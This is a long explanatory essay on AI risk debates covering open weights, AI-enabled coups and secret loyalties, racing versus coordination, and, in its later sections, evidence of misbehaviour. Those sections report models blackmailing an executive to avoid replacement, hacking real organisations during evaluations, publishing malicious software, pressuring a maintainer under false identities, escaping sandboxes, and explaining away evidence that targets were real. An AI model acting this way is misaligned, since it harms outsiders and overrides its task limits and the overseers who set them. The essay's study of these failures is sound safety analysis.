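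Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson in May 2026 in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that attackers can skip the slow adoption process, and said their case on misuse rests on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They object to extraordinary measures because these restrict people before any harm has occurred, put the burden on companies that did not cause it, and tend to bypass normal lawmaking. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, a permanent inspectorate and sometimes military force, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI, and think hostile states can match the best models within months. They would rather spend money on resilience, meaning many separate defences across society, so that safety doesn't depend on controlling a single chokepoint.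 Testing new models early could give defenders time to prepare.

If rivals can catch up within months, a country gains less by racing. An agreement to hold back dangerous models would also be less useful, because the same knowledge would soon spread to anyone outside it. Racing could still bring a large advantage if the lead became decisive within those months, as people who expect an intelligence explosion fear.

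They revised part of their view after incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke out of tests. Their September essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), acknowledged three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also not expected AI to improve so quickly at hacking, because they had underrated how uneven its abilities could be.

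Kapoor and Narayanan still think the incidents fit their "continuity hypothesis", that bad behaviour will become obvious before it becomes catastrophic. The agents were poor at hiding their tracks, did relatively little damage and caused a fierce public reaction. Kapoor and Narayanan say known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. By control they mean security measures that limit what an agent can do even if its goals are bad, and they think extra money would achieve more if spent on control than on alignment. They don't consider control a solved problem, and expect it to keep pace with AI only if companies invest enough. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

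One weakness in the evidence for continuity is that people hear only about agents that failed to hide what they did, not those that succeeded. The lack of any large unexplained disaster is still mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how more capable agents will behave.

The admission about precautions matters most for the dispute over rivalry. If companies failed to use methods they already had, Barrat was right that safeguards would fall behind, whether or not AI is a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan are still optimistic about the technology, but they now trust its developers less and propose standards for how AI companies organise their safety work. The standards are meant to slow frontier development to a safer pace and end the attitude of "move fast and break things".

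Narayanan said in July that the framework behind their forecast holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that could drive an intelligence explosion. Most of the delays he describes come between a laboratory's discovery and its use by the rest of society. A company that uses its own AI to build the next one can avoid many of them, since it doesn't have to persuade hospitals or courts to change how they work.

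In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole disagreement depends on whether AI can eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. If it can do most jobs but not all, people will remain necessary. The blogger sees no barrier to AI doing them all, because a developer can pay people to record themselves doing almost any task and then train a model on the recordings.

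In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) seek to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, which is one aim of the new research organisation they announced on 10 November. They accept that AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, but see a growing gap between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly, as models are improving so fast that the result may not last.

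The two camps disagree less about the near future than their reputations suggest. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), which Kapoor wrote with people from both sides, says AI functions mostly as a normal, tool-like technology until strong AGI arrives. Both sides therefore expected offices to adopt AI slowly, so statistics showing this can't settle the argument. The title of the Ezra Klein Show's October 2026 interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, sums up the remaining dispute well. A very intelligent machine would still need money, permission and physical equipment to do much. Narayanan expects people to keep controlling these, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find ways of getting them.

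### A tool with an owner

The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has invested in AI companies, goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he describes AI as mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He says it has no goals and will not come to life any more than a toaster will. He regards the idea that it might decide to kill people as superstition.

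Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster is weak because a toaster doesn't make plans. Companies now sell AI agents that choose their own steps towards a goal, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them, which nobody had told them to do. A system doesn't have to be alive to do this. Andreessen could fairly say that people were at fault, since better security would have stopped the agents. But the owner of a tool doesn't normally need security to protect other people from the tool's own plans.

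Andreessen admits that AI will help bad people, but he thinks that existing laws already forbid most of what they would do, and that governments and companies should use AI to strengthen their defences.

Andreessen objects most strongly to delay. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, also from 2023, he writes that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". The wording is extreme, but the moral point is reasonable, because people do die waiting for a cure. Whether the harm from delay outweighs the danger from AI depends on how large each is.

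About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 6 million more deaths, or 0.075% of a world population of 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, the figure Belrose and Pope gave, the delay would have to remove about a thirteenth of it. If AI could prevent nearly every death, as Kurzweil hopes, the delay would have to remove about three quarters of that risk.

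Someone who puts the risk of AI killing everyone at 1% could reasonably support either speeding up or delaying its development, depending on how much good they expect from AI and how useful they think the extra time would be. Andreessen puts the risk at practically zero, so for him any delay is a pure loss. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for caution, because extinction would prevent them from ever living.

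He worries more about rivalry than about AI itself. He wants companies to compete as hard as they can, and opposes rules that would protect large ones from start-ups. But he also says the greatest risk of AI is that China will achieve global dominance in it and the West will not. This amounts to answering yes to the easy-control test, since he believes AI that obeys its owner perfectly could still be disastrous in the hands of the wrong government. He wants the West to win the race rather than negotiate an end to it.

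### The myth of the thinking machine

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped invent virtual reality and has worked at Microsoft since 2006, also rejects the idea that AI is a creature. But he is much more worried than Andreessen about the people who build and sell it. In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), he argues that the algorithms are useful and that the harm comes from the myth that engineers are creating a superior form of life.

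Lanier's example is automatic translation. A translation program seems to understand languages, but it works by combining examples from millions of human translators, and it keeps needing new ones as slang and current events change. Companies take this work without paying for it, while translators' incomes fall. Lanier compares the arrangement to a religion that asks people to build pyramids for a god but really benefits the priests. The more a company presents its program as an independent mind, the more easily people forget those whose work went into it.

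Lanier also describes a thought experiment in which anyone can print small, cheap assassination drones. In one version, teenagers or terrorists use them to kill people, and in the other, an AI takes over the printers and does the same. Lanier thinks the difference hardly matters. In his view, the danger comes from the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world, and society has to control the drones whoever or whatever directs them. He thinks people in technology prefer to talk about runaway AI because it lets them avoid this difficult political problem.

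The argument works for a single dangerous device, but less well for a system that can use many different ones. A capable AI that couldn't get drones might hack a power station or pay someone to help it, and society can't lock up every computer and laboratory that might do harm. Police can arrest terrorists or deter them with the threat of prison, but neither method has an obvious equivalent for a program that can copy itself. Lanier also wrote that no algorithm was good enough to run such an attack, but that was in 2014, twelve years ago.

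In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, Lanier compared AI to the Boeing 737 Max, an airliner whose flight-correction software caused two crashes that killed 346 people. He blamed the way Boeing had sold the software, trained pilots and withheld information, and said that the malignancy lay in "the surrounding material" and not in the core technology. He was only partly right about the aircraft, because the software's design was also at fault. It relied on a single sensor and repeatedly forced the nose down when that sensor failed. But Boeing was also hurrying to compete with a new Airbus, so the case combines bad engineering with commercial pressure, as the Uber crash did.

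Lanier told UnHerd that he was "not anti-doomist" and that people might confuse themselves into extinction by trusting their own code too much. He declined to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development because he thought it treated AI as an alien being, which nobody would know how to regulate. If people saw AI as a mixture of human work, he argued, they could trace a chatbot's strange answer to the soap opera or story it was imitating, and pay the people whose work was most valuable. When the interviewer asked whether this was just a comforting way to talk, Lanier replied that the mystical view of AI was the comfortable one, because it lets people admire their inventions without taking responsibility for them.

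A person can think AI is harmless and its makers are dangerous without blaming a lack of coordination. A monopoly that took people's work without paying, or sold chatbots as trustworthy companions, would do the harm Lanier describes even if it had no rivals. He would therefore answer yes to the no-rivals test if the lone developer behaved as companies do now, though for a different reason from Yudkowsky and Soares. An agreement among companies to slow down would do little to help the translators if every company kept the same business model.

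His argument does suggest one way the myth could worsen a race. Amber Sinha similarly says in her Tech Policy Press article *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) that misleading language about AI misdirects public concern and distorts policy. Her opening example is President Trump's September 2026 speech to the United Nations, in which he proposed calling the technology "super intelligence" and said that whoever wins it wins. A government that believes in an all-powerful machine has a strong motive to get one before its enemies do. But if such a machine is possible, calling AI a tool or a mixture of human work could be just as misleading, and it would give governments less reason to agree on limits.

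## The view that many competing developers are safer than a few coordinated ones

Some people who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more afraid of having too few developers than too many, because they fear concentration of power most. They think Barrat's international agency could add to the danger, since whoever ran it would decide who may build AI.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, holds a moderate version of this view. In *d/acc* (2025), he warns that with centralised control "the center is often itself the source of risk". One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spread through the air, a mistake that affected everyone who relied on it.

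### How a small group could seize a state

A would-be dictator has always needed other people's help. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this dependence restrains governments. Soldiers and police can refuse particular orders, and they can overthrow a government that mistreats the population they come from, or stand aside while others do. AI systems that did the work of soldiers, police and intelligence analysts could weaken both restraints, and better surveillance could help a state stop protests before they grew.

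*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group might use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to later models, including some that armed forces eventually buy. Or the leaders of an AI project could keep their strongest model to themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack into military systems and design weapons.

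*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical case of this last kind, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. An ordinary coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might reveal the plot. With a model doing most of the work, the executive's group could stay very small.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a leading company or country could make a temporary advantage permanent by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation in its favour.

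Competing developers offer the most protection against a group that keeps its best model to itself. If five companies have similar models, plotters in one of them face opponents with comparable tools. But five companies offer much less protection against a head of state who can order all of them to supply obedient systems. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) compares AI with the old practice of dividing a country's armed forces so that no commander can easily seize power. The equivalent for AI works only if no coalition can disable every check. Several developers that answer to the same government, or rent computers from the same supplier, may therefore provide less protection than the same number of independent developers.

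A coup could also make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it. So even someone who fears only misaligned AI has a reason to worry about who controls it.

### Rivals and open-weight models as a check

Competitors have a motive to look for faults in each other's products. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Anthropic argued in a September 2026 report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic had a commercial interest in finding fault with the model, but other researchers could download and test it themselves.

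*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this kind of scrutiny as one of four benefits of open weights, along with help for researchers, wider use, and the spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories. The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open-weight models to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and is also used by the American military. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the letter in July 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models and some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using models like Kimi K3.

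Gladstein (2026) works for the Human Rights Foundation, training activists to use AI. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, he asks the reader to imagine a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company's servers, where a government might demand them or a spy might steal them. A model that runs on her own laptop keeps them private. It also doesn't require a credit card, which many people living under authoritarian governments can't get.

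Gladstein admits that models small enough to run on a phone can't yet power the kind of assistant activists need. Larger models also come mainly from companies under an authoritarian government, since most capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

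A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. A company that keeps its model closed can screen requests for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons and can shut down a user's account, but a developer has no such control over copies on other people's computers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

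In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. If that gap persists, defenders have about half a year after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model before it reaches models that anyone can download. Developers can't take back a model once they publish it, which is a good reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous it is.

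But the dissident may not need the model that a hacker or a terrorist would want. Bengio and colleagues say the benefits of publishing a model may outweigh the added risk if it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, similarly thinks rules should depend more on a model's abilities and risks than on whether its weights are public. Such rules would be hardest to apply to skills with both helpful and harmful uses, such as finding flaws in software, which helps people repair programs as well as break into them.

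### Defensive technology

Buterin wants people to develop defensive technology faster than offensive technology, without giving more power to a central authority. He calls this d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He thinks free societies do best when defence is easy, and that when attack is easy they risk either a catastrophe or a ruler who takes permanent power by promising protection.

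*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) applies this idea to the story's ending, in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the story gains enormous power while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put air filters and virus detectors in people's buildings.

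Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate detection of infections by three, and even a simple boost to people's immune systems by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so the same measures would reduce that number to one or below and the disease would stop spreading. The factors are guesses, and a weapon that a superintelligence designed might spread in other ways. But Buterin thinks the defences don't have to be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that was already in a powerful position.

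He is similarly hopeful about computer security. An AI that finds software flaws gives an attacker a great advantage if nobody else has one, but if everyone does, programmers can find and fix the flaws before they release their software. To resist manipulation, people could use an AI on their own device that acts in their interest and warns them about deceptive messages.

These defences only work if the leading AI doesn't already control the people and machines that run them. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's post of Buterin's essay. In the AI 2027 scenario, the best AIs have joined forces, so people would be asking them to design defences against themselves, and the AIs could quietly design them badly. Yudkowsky doubted that defences would appear in time without a deliberate effort. He asked why nobody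 had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis when chatbots began causing it.

Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that protecting possible victims is better than hunting down attackers when people can choose between them, but he thought they often can't. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't practical. He thought superintelligence was similar, and that the most powerful AIs had to be aligned whatever defences people had.

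### Letting the most careful developer go first

Another argument for continuing to compete is that someone will build superintelligence soon, whatever anyone else does, so it is better for the most responsible developer to build it first.

American officials usually apply this argument to countries. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, quotes this warning in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) to support his own view. He says his main concern is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. According to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), he wants the United States to slow China's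 AI development and wants mandatory safety tests for all models, open or closed.

Safety-minded companies make a similar argument about themselves. They hope to influence rules and industry habits by staying at the frontier, and a company that is ahead could use some of its lead time for extra safety work.

But every rival can reason this way. A Chinese official who distrusts the United States could make Vance's speech with the countries reversed. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to control the most advanced AI. Some of OpenAI's employees later left to found Anthropic, partly because they wanted to put more emphasis on safety. Both groups had reasons to think they would be more responsible, but they also added to the number of competitors.

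A careful company that joins the race to build superintelligence makes disaster less likely only if the added competition doesn't cancel out the benefit of its caution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless company would certainly build superintelligence on its own, with a 40% risk of disaster. A careful company, whose own risk would be 10%, joins the race and has an even chance of winning. The overall risk falls to the average of the two, or 25%. But if the extra competition raises the careful company's risk to 25% and the careless one's to 55%, the average is 40% again, and joining hasn't reduced the risk. The careful company may also be wrong to think it is the safer one, since two companies can each believe this and at least one of them must be mistaken.

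The argument about countries also assumes that a democracy would remain one after winning. If a small group inside its government or leading company could use the new AI to seize power, a dictator might still end up controlling the technology.

Buterin rejects the idea of a responsible lead because a dominant developer might mean well and still build a misaligned AI, and nobody else would be strong enough to respond. He therefore thinks the belief that America must race to beat China becomes more dangerous if he is right about defence. People who want a balance of power and people who want the right side to win may both oppose an agreement to slow down, but they disagree about what competition should achieve.

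### Whether safety rules protect the leading companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to serve its own interests. Suppose a compulsory safety test costs $10 million. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, while a start-up with $20 million would have to spend half its money. The large company could sincerely believe in the test and still benefit from its effect on competitors.

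In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Mattila tells David Krueger, an AI researcher who wants international limits on AI, that under heavy regulation innovation tends to stagnate while the firms with the best political connections gain power. When Anthropic did not sign the letter defending open-weight models in July 2026, critics accused it of wanting a ban on them to protect its business, which sells access to closed models. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities were a public good.

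Google and OpenAI signed the letter although they too depend on selling closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed out. So a company's business model doesn't reliably predict its position. Supporters of open weights also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run the models, and many start-ups build products on them. A commercial motive is a reason to examine an argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

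Governments can write rules that spare small companies. In 2024, critics said a California bill, SB-1047, threatened open-source AI. Buterin disagreed, because its safety tests would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. But he thought the threshold would soon be outdated, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained an excellent model for a reported $6 million. A cost threshold can miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train, but a threshold low enough to cover it would burden many small developers.

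He prefers to make people legally liable for the damage their AI does. He would even consider making owners liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, to encourage them to secure it. However, neither liability nor most safety rules would restrain armed forces, because governments usually exempt their own militaries and the companies that work closely with them. He thinks armed forces are the most likely source of a disaster involving superintelligence.

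### When more developers would make people safer

If five developers each have an independent 5% risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 23%, provided the others can do nothing once one fails. If the others could stop 80% of such failures, the chance would fall to about 5%, the same as for a single developer with no one to stop it. With ten developers, the others would have to stop about 90% of failures to match the single developer.

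Stopping more than 80% of attempted coups seems possible. The plotters would have to overcome courts, rival companies, parts of their own army and perhaps other countries, and if AIs reliably obey their owners, these opponents could use their own AIs to fight back. Defenders would probably succeed much less often against an uncontrolled AI that released an engineered virus before cities had the filters and detectors Buterin proposes.

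Whether other AI systems could contain a failed one also depends on how far ahead the failed system is. Kokotajlo feared that during an intelligence explosion even a six-month lead would be too much for the defenders to overcome. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expected the extra work of aligning it to take longer than three months. Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-enabled coups*, replied that six months was manageable, because both an AI takeover and building large-scale physical infrastructure would take years. The leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking ability, so they might be close enough to help on Davidson's view but not on Kokotajlo's. An intelligence explosion could also widen the gap quickly, and outsiders don't know how strong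 the companies' unreleased models are.

The rivals might also fail together because, as Demski pointed out, even thousands of companies would use similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden, another co-author of *AI-enabled coups*, added that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter thought one of them might do better by making a deal with people against the others. Someone replied that people could not enforce such a deal.

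Having many developers is therefore a strong protection against the misuse of AI that its owners can control, provided the developers are independent and defence keeps up with attack. But if a single uncontrolled system anywhere is enough to cause disaster, having many developers offers little protection, and each additional one increases the danger. The view also depends on progress being slow enough for defences to spread. Buterin says his arguments become stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive, which is partly why he wants to slow it down.

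### Limits without a single project

Critics of coordination often don't distinguish centralised development from an agreement on limits. In centralised development, countries or companies combine their work in a single project, which then controls the strongest AI. Under an agreement on limits, many developers continue, but none builds anything above a certain level of danger. Davidson objects to a single project, whereas an agreement that nobody may build a superintelligence doesn't give anybody control of one.

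Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that people shouldn't assume a single dominant AI is the only way forward, but he wants countries to regulate AGI together. He says this would create a dominant power only in the sense that the United Nations Security Council is one. A commenter replied that the Security Council is a discouraging model because any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

Krueger tells Mattila that governments have three options. They could let people use AI as they like and hope for the best. They could allow powerful AI to spread but monitor what everyone does on any computer, which Krueger considers dangerous because it concentrates power. The third option, which he prefers, is to get rid of advanced AI chips and the means of making them, and leave ordinary computers alone. That would require less surveillance of individuals, though Mattila thinks it would give governments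 extraordinary authority over private business.

Buterin proposes a less drastic measure, which he would support if liability proved insufficient. Large-scale AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, and would stop working if any of the three refused. In an emergency, the aim would be to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so the three bodies couldn't keep a favoured company running while shutting down its rivals.

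They would still have great power and could misuse it, for example by threatening a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute. But they could not use it to build a stronger AI than everyone else's. An exemption for armed forces would remove that protection. If companies had to stop while military projects continued, the agreement would produce the concentration of power its critics fear.

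## Would a single careful developer be safe? Evidence from AI behaviour

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can observe whether a careful developer with no rivals would keep control of one. Researchers can still study how today's models misbehave and whether more patient development would have prevented it.

Until 2026, researchers studying AI behaviour relied mostly on invented situations. The evidence improved a great deal that year, when models from several companies broke into real organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking skills.

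### An invented office

The best-known of the earlier experiments is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Researchers had 16 models from several developers handle email at an invented company. In the main scenario, the model found messages showing that an executive planned to replace it and was hiding an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive backed down. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did in 80%. Instructions against such behaviour made it less common but did not stop it.

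Critics objected that the scenario was contrived because the researchers had placed the secret next to the threat and left the model few milder ways to respond. Anthropic accepted much of this and knew of no similar case in ordinary use. The 96% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office.

The results for Opus 4 count against the critics' other suspicion, that the models were just playing along with an obvious story. Opus 4 made the threat in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was in a test. The comparison relies on the model's own account of whether the situation was real, but it suggests that an artificial setting can make a model look better than it is.

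### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its Claude models had got into outside organisations' computers. All four happened in exercises where a model had to find a hidden piece of data by hacking an invented target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error in a contractor's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, as testers usually do when measuring that skill.

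In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet and published malicious software in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen outside machines installed the software, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

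When Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it regarded them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It changed its mind after running experiments on the records. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the original had received, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of these results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps.

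The researchers also restarted the session just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, and added technical signs that the network was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without these signs. Only a blunt statement that the machine was live on the public internet made it abandon its original route in every run, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

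Reminders about the limits of the task worked for a short time. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder.

So a careful tester could have prevented this incident by disconnecting the network or stating the limits plainly and often. But the test environment did not make Mythos 5 explain away the evidence it saw. A developer that relied on plain instructions would also have to foresee every situation where its model might need them.

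Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It wrote that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In reruns, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. An unreleased research model decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It then realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it carried on.

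An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for abandoning the task failed because of an error in Anthropic's testing software. The model tried to quit seven more times during the session, and also broke into someone else's machine. Poor process seems to have mattered more here than in the other cases, since a working command would probably have ended the session before any harm, but the failure did not force the model to break into the machine.

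A later search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe. That is some evidence that such cases are rare, but in most of those sessions the model would have had no reason or opportunity to attack anyone.

### A test with the internet left on

In July 2026, testers at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 runs in which a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. A configuration error that exposed a network cannot explain these actions, because the testers had turned on internet access deliberately. Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 by Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and about 1% for the other models together.

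In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

The process was poor here too. Cyber Daily reported that the testers had set up the challenge incorrectly, leaving it with no apparent solution and pushing the models towards more extreme methods. The testers also had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear to them that models with alignment training needed to be told.

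AISI doesn't sell AI and has no commercial rival, so the lack of a rival does not guarantee careful work. The race may still affect AISI indirectly, because other people choose the release dates of the models it has to test.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulator with no internet connection. A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. They edited this summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue for up to 50 steps.

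When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly after about four such edits, it usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet the facts about the maintainer made no difference to how often it attacked, which it did in every run they observed, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This makes GPT-4o's refusal of Russell's tumour plan less reassuring, because Mythos 5 could also answer a question correctly and then do the opposite in the middle of a long task. In the replays, six of the seven models often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear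 evidence of a gap in three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which wanting to reach a conclusion distorts how the evidence is assessed. They compiled 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. All the invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion allowed the task to continue. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than weaker Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

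The researchers think the cause is probably training that favours finishing the task, but they had little information about how the companies trained the models. This explanation doesn't require a hidden ambition, and in its own four cases Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything. The behaviour is closer to that of Omohundro's chess robot, which treats a barrier as a problem to solve, than to a secret plan against people.

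AISI had a reason to emphasise the model's faults, since its own testing had gone wrong, while Anthropic had a reason to emphasise the problems with the testing. They shared findings as they worked, so their agreement is not fully independent. But Anthropic's conclusions are more believable because they went against its own interest.

### The same problem at other companies

OpenAI, Meta and Google have had similar incidents. Meta and Google confirmed in 2026 that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. OpenAI's models broke through a barrier meant to isolate their environment, whereas in Anthropic's cases the connection had been left open by mistake.

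Incidents occurred at four companies with separate staff and models, so one firm's bad habits are unlikely to explain them all. But this doesn't show whether the technology or the competition is to blame. The four companies train neural networks in broadly similar ways and compete with one another, so either a shared weakness in the method or a shared shortage of time would produce incidents across the industry.

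### Whether newer models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic ran two comparable tests on its own models. In the first, the model could solve hacking tasks only by going outside the stated limits, and Anthropic counted severely harmful actions, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. In the second, the model could finish ordinary programming work only by breaking out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

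| Model, oldest first | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to leave the sandbox (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models in the table, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 on all three tests. If the same company can cut a dangerous behaviour this much within months, present methods can't be as hopeless as some critics suggest. But both new models had almost perfect results on one test and still did something severely harmful in about a third of runs on another. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's count includes more kinds of action and the AI that ran its simulations was trying to provoke bad behaviour. They do show how much a reassuring result can depend on the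 choice of test. The older Opus 4.6 scored 21% on Anthropic's hacking test, lower than either new model.

The newer models were also better at recognising what the researchers were testing. Mythos 5 suggested that AISI's challenge might be an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. Later Claude models suggested this far more often, and generally behaved well when they did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say with confidence whether the models had improved or had learned to spot the test.

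If Opus 5 were really as bad as Mythos 5 and behaved well only when it recognised a test, it would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs to get from 60% down to 1%. So unless it recognised the test in nearly every run, some of the improvement was probably real. However, researchers can't measure how often it did just by reading its chain of thought, because models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour.

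Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that recognizes a simulation may do things it would never do to a real person. In every run of Anthropic's hacking test in which a model did severe harm, the model had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's challenges, but in 89% of runs it had written that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its rate on a real network could be lower. However, Mythos 5 described a real network as simulated, so outsiders have little protection even if a model does harm only when it believes nothing is real.

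Two of the eight models never tried to deliver malicious code. One was Opus 5.5, a newer Claude model, which mostly cited the limits of the task or the harm. The other was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which mainly cited practical obstacles. Its successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, tried at rates of 7% and 32%. GPT-5.5's good behaviour may therefore have come partly from limited ability, which was not a result of more careful alignment and would not restrain a more capable model.

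### What more care in training can do

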